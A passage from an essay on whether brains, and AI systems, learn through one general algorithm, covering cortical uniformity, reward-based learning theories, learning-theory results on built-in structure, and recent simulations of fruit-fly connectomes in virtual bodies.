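Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who co-founded the company Numenta to study the neocortex, popularised the hypothesis in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He read Mountcastle as showing that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar "processing function". Circuits could process signals alike without learning much, so the general learning claim also requires that cortical regions share a way of learning.

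Some anatomy fits the hypothesis. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated a disputed count from 1980 and confirmed that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex is the same across five areas and five species, although the areas differ in thickness. But areas with equal numbers of neurons could still have different wiring. The cortical column is also a doubtful unit of processing. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that it may have no function. It is also unclear how many neuroscientists accept the hypothesis. *Survey on cortical uniformity* was sent to 135 experts and received six replies.

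Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, gave the idea the name many AI researchers know it by, the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. In a set of slides that uses the name, Ng (2013) illustrated the idea with an experiment in which surgeons rerouted signals from animals' eyes to the auditory cortex. He has since told students that much of intelligence might come from one algorithm or a handful, but that he doesn't know whether the brain works this way.

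Ng and his students also tested the hypothesis in simulation. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues compared five learning algorithms with recordings from the cortical areas that first receive sights, sounds and touch. The algorithms received no rewards or right answers. Each learned a set of features from which only a few were needed to describe any one input. For vision, the team used patches of ten outdoor photographs, and for hearing, a mixture of speech and natural sounds. For touch, volunteers in latex gloves made 1,248 grasps of objects dusted with white powder, which marked where each object had pressed.

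All five algorithms learned features that resembled the preferences of real neurons. They learned to detect edges at particular angles when trained on the photographs, and features confined to a single finger when trained on data from the gloves. The team then altered the inputs to imitate experiments on young animals. Kittens in one experiment had worn goggles that mostly let through lines at one angle, and rats in another had grown up hearing a repeated tone. The algorithms came to favour that angle and that tone, as the animals' neurons had.

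None of the five algorithms reproduced the timing of responses in auditory cortex or the neurons in visual cortex that respond to simple blobs. A more serious problem is that all five fitted about equally well, so vision could use one and hearing another, and the neurons would look much the same. The study therefore shows that a single algorithm could account for some basic features of three senses, but not that the three areas share one.

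### Versions of the universal learner

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins writes that the neocortex "knows almost nothing" at birth and uses a single evolved algorithm for everything it does. But he thinks this algorithm learns mainly through movement. Someone who has never seen a stapler will walk around it, turn it over and press it. Each movement changes what they sense, and the cortex combines the sensations with their locations to build a three-dimensional model of the object. The learner therefore needs some way of moving, but Hawkins thinks this need not be physical, since a program could "move" through the web by following links. He also thinks that the deep networks of the time lacked essential features of the cortical algorithm, so their success was not his reason for believing that the cortex uses a single algorithm.

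Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gave a more explicit statement in 2015. He defined a "universal learning machine" as a system that starts with an initial preference among possible programs, a measure of how good outcomes are, and a general procedure for improving its own program. He argued that the brain is such a machine. In his view, its learning and reward systems are innate, along with a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and it learns all its significant mental procedures. He was arguing against the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that the mind consists largely of mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks.

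One of Cannell's readers objected that specialised areas sit in the same places in different people, and even in different species. Cannell answered that location could explain this, with the primary visual area becoming visual because it is closest to the signals from the eyes. This explains areas near the point where a sense enters the cortex well, but areas many steps further on less well. The reader also pointed out that damage to one area can cause a specific, lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that both theories predict this, because damaging hardware destroys whatever software it holds. When the reader asked why another area doesn't take over if the usual one is malformed from birth, Cannell said that this happens all the time, but that retraining is slow. Experiments are needed to determine how completely other areas take over.

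Cannell also protected his hypothesis from several kinds of evidence. He argued that a brain's failure to learn something might only reflect limited time or capacity, just as an old computer chip might be unable to finish a calculation in our lifetimes. He also argued that systematic errors in human reasoning might only show that people hadn't had enough time or motivation to learn better methods. Both replies are reasonable, but together they leave few observations of behaviour that could count against the hypothesis. He estimated that an adult mind is 99.999 per cent a cultural product, measured by information. Even if that were right, the rest could matter enormously, because a rule that takes little information to specify, such as one that makes food rewarding, can influence what an animal does every day of its life.

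The neuroscientist David Eagleman comes closest to saying that bodies plug into brains. He calls his view the "Potato Head" model, after the toy with detachable eyes, ears and nose. In his account, the principles of the brain had to evolve only once. New sense organs could then evolve, since the brain would learn to use whatever signals they sent. His 2020 book *Livewired* extends this into a general account of how the brain shapes itself by interacting with the world.

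Reviewing the book, O'Mara (2021), a brain researcher at Trinity College Dublin, praised its chapter on people who receive sound through their skin. But he thought Eagleman had neglected evolution, the small chance events during development that make even identical twins differ, and the brain's constant activity without outside prompting. If the effects of chance events and this activity last, two people with the same genes and feedback could still behave differently, which would count against the strong version of the feedback claim. O'Mara also pointed out that Eagleman describes the brain as very different from a digital computer and, a few pages later, as acting like a general-purpose one.

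According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues that intelligence doesn't depend on the material it runs on. This claim, called multiple realizability, is separate from the plug-in brain picture. Agüera y Arcas comes closer to that picture in Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of the book, where he writes that the trick behind intelligence is "simple, generic, and universal". The trick is to predict what comes next from what came before. He says he reached this conclusion because he is convinced that today's AI systems are truly intelligent.

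Agüera y Arcas nevertheless gives the body a large role. He argues that the brain serves the muscles at least as much as the muscles serve the brain. Each eye's position has three angles, but six muscles control it, and a brain has to learn which signals produce which movements. It can learn this because development has already routed the relevant nerves to roughly the right areas. He also addresses a well-known problem for theories of prediction: a creature could make its future perfectly predictable by sitting in a dark room. He answers that living things must also predict internal variables such as hunger and tiredness, which evolution has tied to survival.

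The table shows how these views differ on the matters that the plug-in brain picture combines.

| Proponent | What one process explains | What is already fitted to the body | What drives learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | Everything the neocortex does | Reflexes and basic behaviours, in older parts of the brain | Changes in sensation caused by movement |
| Ng | Perhaps much of intelligence | Not discussed | Whatever data an area receives |
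| Cannell | All significant mental procedures | Parts of the reward system and a few simple circuits | Reward |
| Eagleman | How the brain uses any sense organ | Little, beyond the sense organs themselves | Interaction with the world |
| Agüera y Arcas | Intelligence in general | The routing of nerves, and needs such as hunger | Success or failure of predictions |

Hawkins, Cannell and Agüera y Arcas all allow for parts of the brain that suit a particular body from the start. They apply the idea of a nearly blank learner mainly to the cortex.

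### What engineers learned from building general systems

Ng's slides also show why the hypothesis appealed to engineers. Suppose a program has to pick out photographs of motorbikes. The brightness of any two pixels is almost no help, but the presence of handlebars and wheels helps a lot. For years, engineers therefore designed such "features" by hand and trained their programs on them, with separate collections for images, sound and text. Ng complained that this work was difficult and slow and needed experts. An algorithm that found its own features in any kind of data would make most of this work unnecessary. That was a good reason to look for such an algorithm, but it was not evidence about whether the brain contains one.

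Computing also makes it easy to think of bodies as interchangeable. The same program can run on different machines, and a camera or keyboard plugs into any of them. Antikythera notes that engineers usually build robots on the same plan, with separate parts for sensing and movement arranged around a central decision-maker. Someone used to this plan may see a body as one more peripheral. Agüera y Arcas thinks the plan is almost entirely wrong for brains, where sensory and motor areas constantly exchange signals and predict each other.

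The engineers' successes are better evidence. By 2015 researchers at DeepMind had used one learning procedure, with the same settings, to train networks to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score, with a new network for each game. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. That same year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network architecture for translating text, which others soon adapted to images. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single transformer with one set of weights that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mainly by imitating records of what other systems and people did, so it shows that one network can hold many skills but not that it could have discovered them.

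Closely related methods can learn to see, translate and play Go, which makes it more believable that the cortex does something similar. Before these results, it was reasonable to suspect that each task required a different kind of mechanism. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to identify objects matched activity in the brain's vision circuits better than any other model, according to Stanford University's *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*. They later found similar results for hearing. But these studies compared trained networks with developed brains, so the match would be just as close if evolution had produced part of the brain's solution before birth.

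The engineering provides much less evidence about whether a network can adapt to any body, since programs that play Atari or Go have no body and only choose button presses or board moves.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton drew a broader lesson from this history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. Putting researchers' own understanding of a problem into a program is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In his examples, deep search beat human chess knowledge, statistical methods beat hand-written rules about speech, and learned features beat hand-designed ones in vision. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and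 that researchers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity for themselves.

Sutton's lesson is about search as well as learning. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions and evaluated them with a function its designers had largely built by hand. Its win supports Sutton's point about computation, but it was not a general learner. The lesson also compares research strategies over decades, during which computers become much cheaper. A newborn animal can't wait for a bigger brain and may have only minutes to learn to stand, so an approach that works best for engineers in the long run could be fatal for it.

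The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that Sutton had overlooked how much human design remained. Convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people built this property into them. Sutton had acknowledged that modern vision systems use convolution, so the two disagree partly about how much built-in structure a method can have and still count as general. Sutton does not regard language models as a clear success for his principle. In a 2025 interview he said they use huge amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge, because they learn from text people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

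### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup published "Reward is enough", an ambitious defence of something close to the feedback claim. They propose that intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

The argument begins with the standard definitions of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, and its body, if it has one, counts as part of the environment. This convention makes the body something to learn about, like the rest of the environment, but it doesn't show that an agent could master any body it was given.

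Silver and his colleagues assume that rewards of this kind can represent a wide range of goals. They argue that even a simple goal calls for many abilities if the world is rich enough. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and perhaps mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might benefit from understanding tides, persuading people to help, or setting up a company. They therefore think researchers don't need separate objectives for perception, language and social intelligence.

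The last premise is that a sufficiently powerful agent, learning by trial and error, would in practice acquire the abilities that help it earn reward. The paper presents this as a conjecture and gives no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. If it is true, powerful reinforcement learning could lead to artificial general intelligence. The paper's best example is AlphaZero, which developed sophisticated strategies when its only reward was for the result of the game.

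Some replies concern the assumption about goals. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in 2021 that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a robot visits two rooms in turn and goes left or right in each. Its owner is happy if it always goes left or always goes right, but not if it mixes the two. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. For both acceptable habits to be best, L₁ + L₂ must equal R₁ + R₂, and neither mixture may earn more. If L₁ were greater than R₁, going left and then right would earn L₁ + R₂, which is more than R₁ + R₂. If R₁ were greater, going right and then left would earn more than going left twice. So L₁ = R₁, and therefore L₂ = R₂. The mixtures then earn as much as the acceptable habits, so the reward can't rule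 them out.

The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on which way the robot went last time. The proof therefore shows a limit of one simple kind of reward and doesn't refute the broader idea. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a more practical objection. They argued that real agents have several conflicting goals and do better to track them separately than to merge them into one number. An animal that has learned about food and danger separately can change its behaviour as soon as it becomes hungrier, while one that has learned only their combined value may have to learn again.

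The conjecture about learning seems to me the weakest step, but the difficulty can be stated without relying on anyone's judgment.

If a useful result requires the right choice at each of 20 steps, with four options at each step, random trial will find it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts (4²⁰), and the learner gets no guidance from the reward until then. A pebble collector would be very unlikely to found a company by chance. Real squirrels avoid this problem because evolution has already given them useful tendencies. The paper allows for this, noting that a newborn gazelle may need innate knowledge to escape predators, so its thesis is compatible with a great deal of built-in structure.

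### A general learner with a built-in teacher

The essay in Asterisk starts from a similar difficulty. An animal rewarded only for surviving and reproducing would get the reward too late to learn from it. The essay adopts Byrnes's solution, which divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, which include the hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum as well as the neocortex. The steering subsystem, which consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies many intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species, so young squirrels are interested in acorns while human infants attend to faces and voices.

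A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no hardwired circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. To explain how learned concepts can trigger such reactions, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem includes circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to laugh or to flee. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, as in tickling. The Thought Assessor for laughter learns which patterns of thought come before this response, and can later connect laughter with a joke without the steering subsystem having to process the joke's meaning.

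Some evidence supports parts of this account. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the innate complexity. But these regions also control body temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can use more than one teaching signal. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song than expected, and this signal changes when the bird sings to a mate. None of these findings shows that Thought Assessors exist, and according to the essay, the details of the theory are far from validated.

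In the revised picture, most complex abilities still come from general learning, but only the learning subsystem is a general learner. The brain as a whole is no longer independent of the body, since its reflexes and many of its rewards suit a particular species. The learning subsystem could still be largely independent of the body, if its large-scale wiring isn't specific to one kind of body.

The feedback claim holds in a weaker form. Feedback still directs learning, but reflexes don't have to be learned, and much of the feedback comes from inside the brain. In the formula B = F(s, m, w, f, t), the feedback f depends partly on the initial state s. Two animals with the same body and the same experiences could receive different rewards because they were born with different steering subsystems. Controlling everything that happens to an animal would therefore not fully determine what it finds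 rewarding.

### AI researchers who reject the picture

Chollet's octopus is one of several objections from within AI. In 2014 Marcus, with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, argued in *Science* that neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on whether the cortex repeats a single basic circuit, and that there was little evidence that a uniform design could explain everything the cortex does. They listed ten kinds of computation they thought were fundamentally different. Byrnes tried to explain how one algorithm could handle all ten. Even a successful explanation would show only that one algorithm could be enough, since the cortex might still use several.

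In a 2019 interview, Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because we can't imagine most of the tasks we would fail at. The optic nerve, for example, has about a million fibres. If each is simply on or off, there are 2 raised to the power 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort the possible patterns into two groups, and a brain could learn only a minute fraction of them. The same is true of any physical learner, so this limit alone doesn't distinguish a brain with specialised wiring from a very flexible one.

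LeCun's other example does distinguish them. In it, a device scrambles the fibres of an infant's optic nerve, always in the same way. All the information from the eye still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points no longer arrive side by side. A network in which every unit receives every pixel would learn equally well from scrambled and normal pictures, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage, because it looks for patterns in small patches. LeCun is sure that the infant would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tested this on a child, but if he is right, the visual cortex relies on an orderly map of the retina that exists before the infant learns to see.

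## How much must be built in before learning starts

LeCun's scrambled optic nerve suggests that a learner's wiring can limit what it learns. One family of mathematical results is narrower than it sounds and does not show the opposite, that a large enough network can do anything.

### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published what are now called universal approximation theorems. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error greater than zero. Some network with a single layer of hidden units stays within that margin of f for every input in the range. Its output has the form

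g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here N is the number of hidden units, σ (sigma) is a fixed S-shaped function, and the a's, w's and b's are the adjustable numbers.

The one-input case shows why this works. A hidden unit with a very large weight acts like a switch that turns on when the input passes some value. Subtracting a unit that switches on at 0.4 from one that switches on at 0.3 gives 1 between those values and 0 elsewhere. Ten such pairs, each scaled to the right height, approximate a curve over inputs from 0 to 1 in ten steps, and more pairs approximate it more closely.

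The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee a manageable number of units. The obvious extension of the construction to several inputs needs a block for every combination of steps. One simulated fly body has 148 sensors, so ten steps per sensor would require 10¹⁴⁸ blocks. Many functions need far fewer units.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three units. No known method solves every such case in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. Gradient descent often succeeds in large networks anyway, but researchers learned this from experiments.

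The theorem is also silent about how much data a learner needs. A lookup table can represent any continuous function as finely as you like, yet it contains nothing useful about a situation until the learner has met that situation. A standard result in learning theory shows how built-in structure reduces the need for data. Suppose a learner chooses among H possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be below ε if the number of examples, n, satisfies

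n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If it takes 1,000 bits to single out one rule, H is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 7,000 examples are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 10 per cent. If built-in structure narrows the choice to rules that 100 bits can single out, 740 examples are enough, provided the correct rule is still among them. The formula also assumes that examples arrive independently and resemble the later tests. These assumptions are optimistic for an animal, which may be unable to continue learning after its first bad fall.

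### Why every learner has a bias

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that a learner can't do without a preference for some rules over others. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose an animal meets berries that are red or green and large or small. That makes four kinds of berry and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules about which kinds are safe. After the animal has tried three kinds, two rules still fit, one in which the fourth kind is safe and one in which it isn't. If both are equally likely, no way of guessing beats tossing a coin. To do better, the animal must favour one rule, perhaps the one that depends only on colour, and live in a world where that preference tends to be right.

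Chollet used this theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. MIRI's reply quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". The problem is the equal weighting, which makes a world where a million heads in a row tell you nothing about the next flip just as likely as ours.

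A built-in preference for regularity is enough for a learner to exploit a regular world, and that preference need not include any information about a body. Yudkowsky's most extreme example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that assigns a starting probability to every pattern a computer could generate. The probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates the pattern. Given enough data, the method would learn to predict the movements of any body that a reasonably short program could describe, though no real computer can run the method.

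Even a learner that starts out favoring short programs could have built-in assumptions about bodies. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a ready-made command for "arm", programs about arms are short. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, so Yudkowsky rightly says the effect is bounded. But 20 extra bits lower a program's starting probability about a million-fold, and a newborn may not have time to gather enough evidence to make up the difference. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a successful learner has an inductive bias, but it doesn't show whether any of that bias concerns limbs.

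### The genome is too small and life is too short

One common argument for a nearly blank brain is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. With about 10¹¹ neurons to choose from, naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Proponents conclude that experience must supply the missing detail.

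Geoffrey Hinton made a related argument in an online question-and-answer session in 2014. He noted that we have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for about 10⁹ seconds (a little over 30 years), which works out to 10⁵ synapses for every second of life. A few rewards and corrections can't determine that many values, so he concluded that the brain must learn mostly from perception, the only signal that carries enough information.

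Both calculations are sound, but neither settles how much is built in. The comparison with the genome assumes that a brain's connections must be listed one by one. For a square grid of a million neurons, each connected to its four nearest neighbours, a list of the four million connections would fill about 10 megabytes, but the instruction "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" fits on one line. "Connect each neuron to four others at random" is just as short. The size of the genome limits how much arbitrary detail it can specify, but both instructions are well within that limit, and only the first maps neighbouring points on the retina to neighbouring places in the brain.

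The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same calculation in "A critique of pure learning" (2019) and drew almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring encoded in the genome, and that evolution has had to compress this wiring into rules, a constraint he called the genomic bottleneck. The constraint might help, because short rules can't store the details of one environment and so tend to capture what is useful across many. It hardly applies to very small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, which could be listed in under 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

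A bias towards a particular body could also take few bits to specify. Yudkowsky's learner starts as if it had already seen 72 coin flips land heads and 26 land tails, and that bias can be written as two small numbers, or 14 bits. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to prepare a brain for hands, but the size of the genome gives no reason to think they wouldn't fit.

Hinton's calculation assumes that experience has to fix each synapse separately. But networks with many more weights than training examples often learn well, as Wilson's curve-fitting experiments illustrate, because a mild preference for simple solutions settles the weights that the data leave undecided. Hinton's conclusion that animals learn a great deal from perception could still be right, but it doesn't follow that they start with little built in. His figures are hardest to reconcile with a blank learner at the beginning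 of life. Some animals can stand within an hour of birth, but at 10⁵ synapses a second, experience would by then have fixed only 360 million synapses, about one in 280,000 of those in an adult human brain.

### Networks that work before they train

In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether short rules can produce useful behaviour by making a small network generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network, which represents the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

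For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons each can have a million connections between them. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron within its layer, so a small network can take the labels of two neurons as its 20 inputs and describe the connection between them with one output. With 50 hidden units, this network has 1,101 adjustable numbers, about 1/900 as many as a list of all the connections would need.

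Shuvaev and his colleagues used small networks to encode several standard large ones, compressing them by a few orders of magnitude. Before any training of their own, some of the large networks did almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, but not simple ones, the compressed description also helped the network learn related tasks, which fits Zador's suggestion that compression keeps what is general. Gradient descent had fitted the small networks to the task, so the experiment shows that a short description can encode an ability, but not how often evolution has found such descriptions.

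Adam Gaier and David Ha went further in 2019 by searching for networks in which individual weights hardly matter. Their program proposed arrangements of units and connections, gave every connection in a network the same weight, and tested each arrangement with several values of that weight. It kept the arrangements that did well across those values. With a suitable value and no other training, the resulting networks could swing up a pole on a cart and make a simulated two-legged body walk. They also recognised about nine in ten handwritten digits, compared with one in ten by guessing.

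These networks still failed when each connection received its own random weight, so they depended somewhat on their weights. More importantly, the search had scored the walking networks on that particular two-legged body, and this feedback had shaped their wiring over many generations. A network whose weights carry almost no information can therefore start out fitted to a body, so untrained weights do not guarantee a blank slate.

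### Behaviour at birth

Some animals are competent almost from birth. A foal can usually walk within hours, and Zador mentions spiders that are ready to hunt when they hatch. In the 1870s the British naturalist Douglas Spalding put hoods on chicks before they had opened their eyes and removed them one to three days later. Within about fifteen minutes of first seeing light, the chicks were pecking at specks and insects, and he judged their aim nearly perfect. They'd had no chance to learn from visual feedback how far to stretch their necks.

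Behaviour that appears at birth may depend partly on earlier activity. Embryos move, and spontaneous waves of activity cross the retinas of some young mammals before their eyes open. Yudkowsky suggested in his reply to Chollet that a retina could have evolved to send "simple hallucinatory shapes" that help the visual cortex wire itself up, and the real waves may do something similar. In the formula B = F(s, m, w, f, t), such learning would belong to the initial state s if we count experience from birth, and to t if we count from earlier. It would still be a poor example of body-independent learning, because the practice material would have evolved to suit the eyes.

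The pecking chicks are strong evidence against a blank brain but weaker evidence against a blank cortex, or its equivalent in birds, because the pecking might come from what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. A map of a brain's wiring helps researchers find out what the wiring contributes.

### A mapped fly brain in a simulated body

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Newer maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, researchers who published a map in June 2026 found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours, with no single command centre in the brain.

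The argument that a genome is too small to list the brain's connections seems strong for humans but has little force for flies. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) counts 13.4 million connections between pairs of neurons in one of these maps and 25.6 million in another. At about 17 bits per target, listing them would take roughly 230 million and 440 million bits. A fruit fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs, or 360 million bits, so it is about the right size to list the connections if it encoded nothing else. This difference between flies and humans is also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about humans from flies.

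Researchers had already made virtual flies move without a connectome. One, from Google DeepMind and the Janelia Research Campus, used an artificial network trained on the behaviour of real flies (Axios, *What real bodies can show artificial minds*). In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" (quoted in Futurism, *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*).

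Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It explains that the team joined existing models. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, copied from the connectome. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Synapse counts set the strength of the connections, and the sending neuron's predicted chemical type determines whether it excites or inhibits.

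The walking came from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, not from that wiring. Eon's brain model has no nerve cord. The team read the activity of a handful of neurons, mostly "descending" neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two types steered and another set the speed, and the controllers turned these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how much each neuron's firing should affect the body. It describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because that activity barely influenced behaviour.

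Eon's account gives no score for how well the fly performed. The 95 per cent accuracy figure that circulated with the video refers to the earlier brain model, which had no body, according to *The first multi behavior brain upload*, Human Progress' repost of the company's announcement. Philip Shiu, who built that model and now leads engineering at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

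Two weeks later, a University of Washington team answered with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the 302-neuron worm connectome to a fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons and left the worm's wiring fixed. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 leg actuators, and the resulting model walked very much like a fly.

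All the learning took place in the converter and none in the worm's brain, so this only looks like a plug-in brain. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. Their reviewers pointed out that they hadn't tried one, and that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. Even so, the experiment shows that realistic movement is poor evidence that a model's wiring is responsible for it. The same caution applies to hobbyist videos. Mineault (2026) examined several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

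Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) made the missing comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They kept the connectome's connections fixed but trained nearly everything else, including the properties of each neuron and the links to the body. The network first imitated an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to a rewired connectome, a random network and an ordinary layered network. In the test with the sharpest turns, the connectome's average error in direction was 8.3 degrees, compared with between 13 and 14 degrees for the rewired and ordinary networks and 125 degrees for the random one.

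The connectome also learned fastest, so its wiring seems to act as an inductive bias that makes fly movement easier to learn. The model treats the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while the other connectome models described here treat it as inhibitory, so the connectome's advantage evidently doesn't depend on getting the sign of every connection right. Jin and colleagues used only one simulated fly body, so their comparison doesn't show whether the bias is specific to that body or would help with any body. Running the same four networks in a body with different limbs would help to separate the two possibilities.

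### Running the wiring without training

A stricter test is to train nothing. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord with parameters taken unchanged from the earlier brain model. Two fixed rules linked the network to a body. One turned smells and looming objects into sensory activity, and the other turned leg motor neuron activity into steps. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources placed behind walls, but 18 per cent after the team shuffled the connections while keeping the number and sign of each neuron's links.

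Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt the model and found a simpler explanation for this result than a navigation system in the wiring. The odour rule for the legs slowed those on the side with the stronger smell, which turned the fly towards it. The network contributed only one number to this steering, the "valence", which measured how strongly its output favoured approach over avoidance. When he switched the odour rule off, the intact fly found 1.9 sources on average, no better than wandering at random. He then switched the rule back on and compared the networks with the valence left free and with it fixed at +1.

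| Network | Sources found, valence set by the network | Sources found, valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Neurons for smell learning removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the number fixed, the damaged networks navigated about as well as the intact one. The intact fly in the rebuild found only 22.8 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original, and the rebuild missed the fidelity standard Muñoz Arias had set beforehand. Even so, the results make the hand-written rule the more likely source of the navigation.

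The wiring did produce several smaller functions without help. In simulations of both a male and a female connectome, sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This response survived when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type but disappeared under broader shuffles, as expected if genes specify which types of neuron connect but not the exact partners. In most tests, a reflex that resists a push on a leg joint depended on the exact partners as well as the neuron types.

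The same reflex kept working despite large changes in how the legs produce force. He replaced the simulated muscles with motors, springs and other actuators in 20 arrangements for each connectome, and the reflex still worked in 39 of the 40 cases. But the legs kept their shape and joints, and the right sensors stayed connected to the right motor neurons. The result shows that the reflex doesn't depend on one kind of muscle, but not that it would work in a different body.

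Neither connectome could hold the fly upright, coordinate its six legs or keep it stable in flight. These failures don't show that flies learn such skills from feedback, because a connectome leaves out much of what a living fly has. It records how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong they are, and it omits most direct electrical connections. Minnick and colleagues, for example, had to add an electrical connection by hand before the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could activate the jump muscle's motor neuron in their model.

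The maps also come from adult flies, so they include any changes experience had made to the wiring. A newly emerged fly would be a better guide to what exists before learning, and comparing its wiring with an older fly's would show how much of the adult wiring comes from experience.

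## Training experiments and whether feedback decides what is learned

A wiring map can show what an animal's brain might do without further learning, while a training experiment shows what a learner does with feedback chosen by the experimenter. If feedback decides what is learned, rewarding an action should be enough to establish it, and any signal should work about as well as any other as a warning of harm. Psychologists who followed Thorndike and Skinner assumed both for decades.

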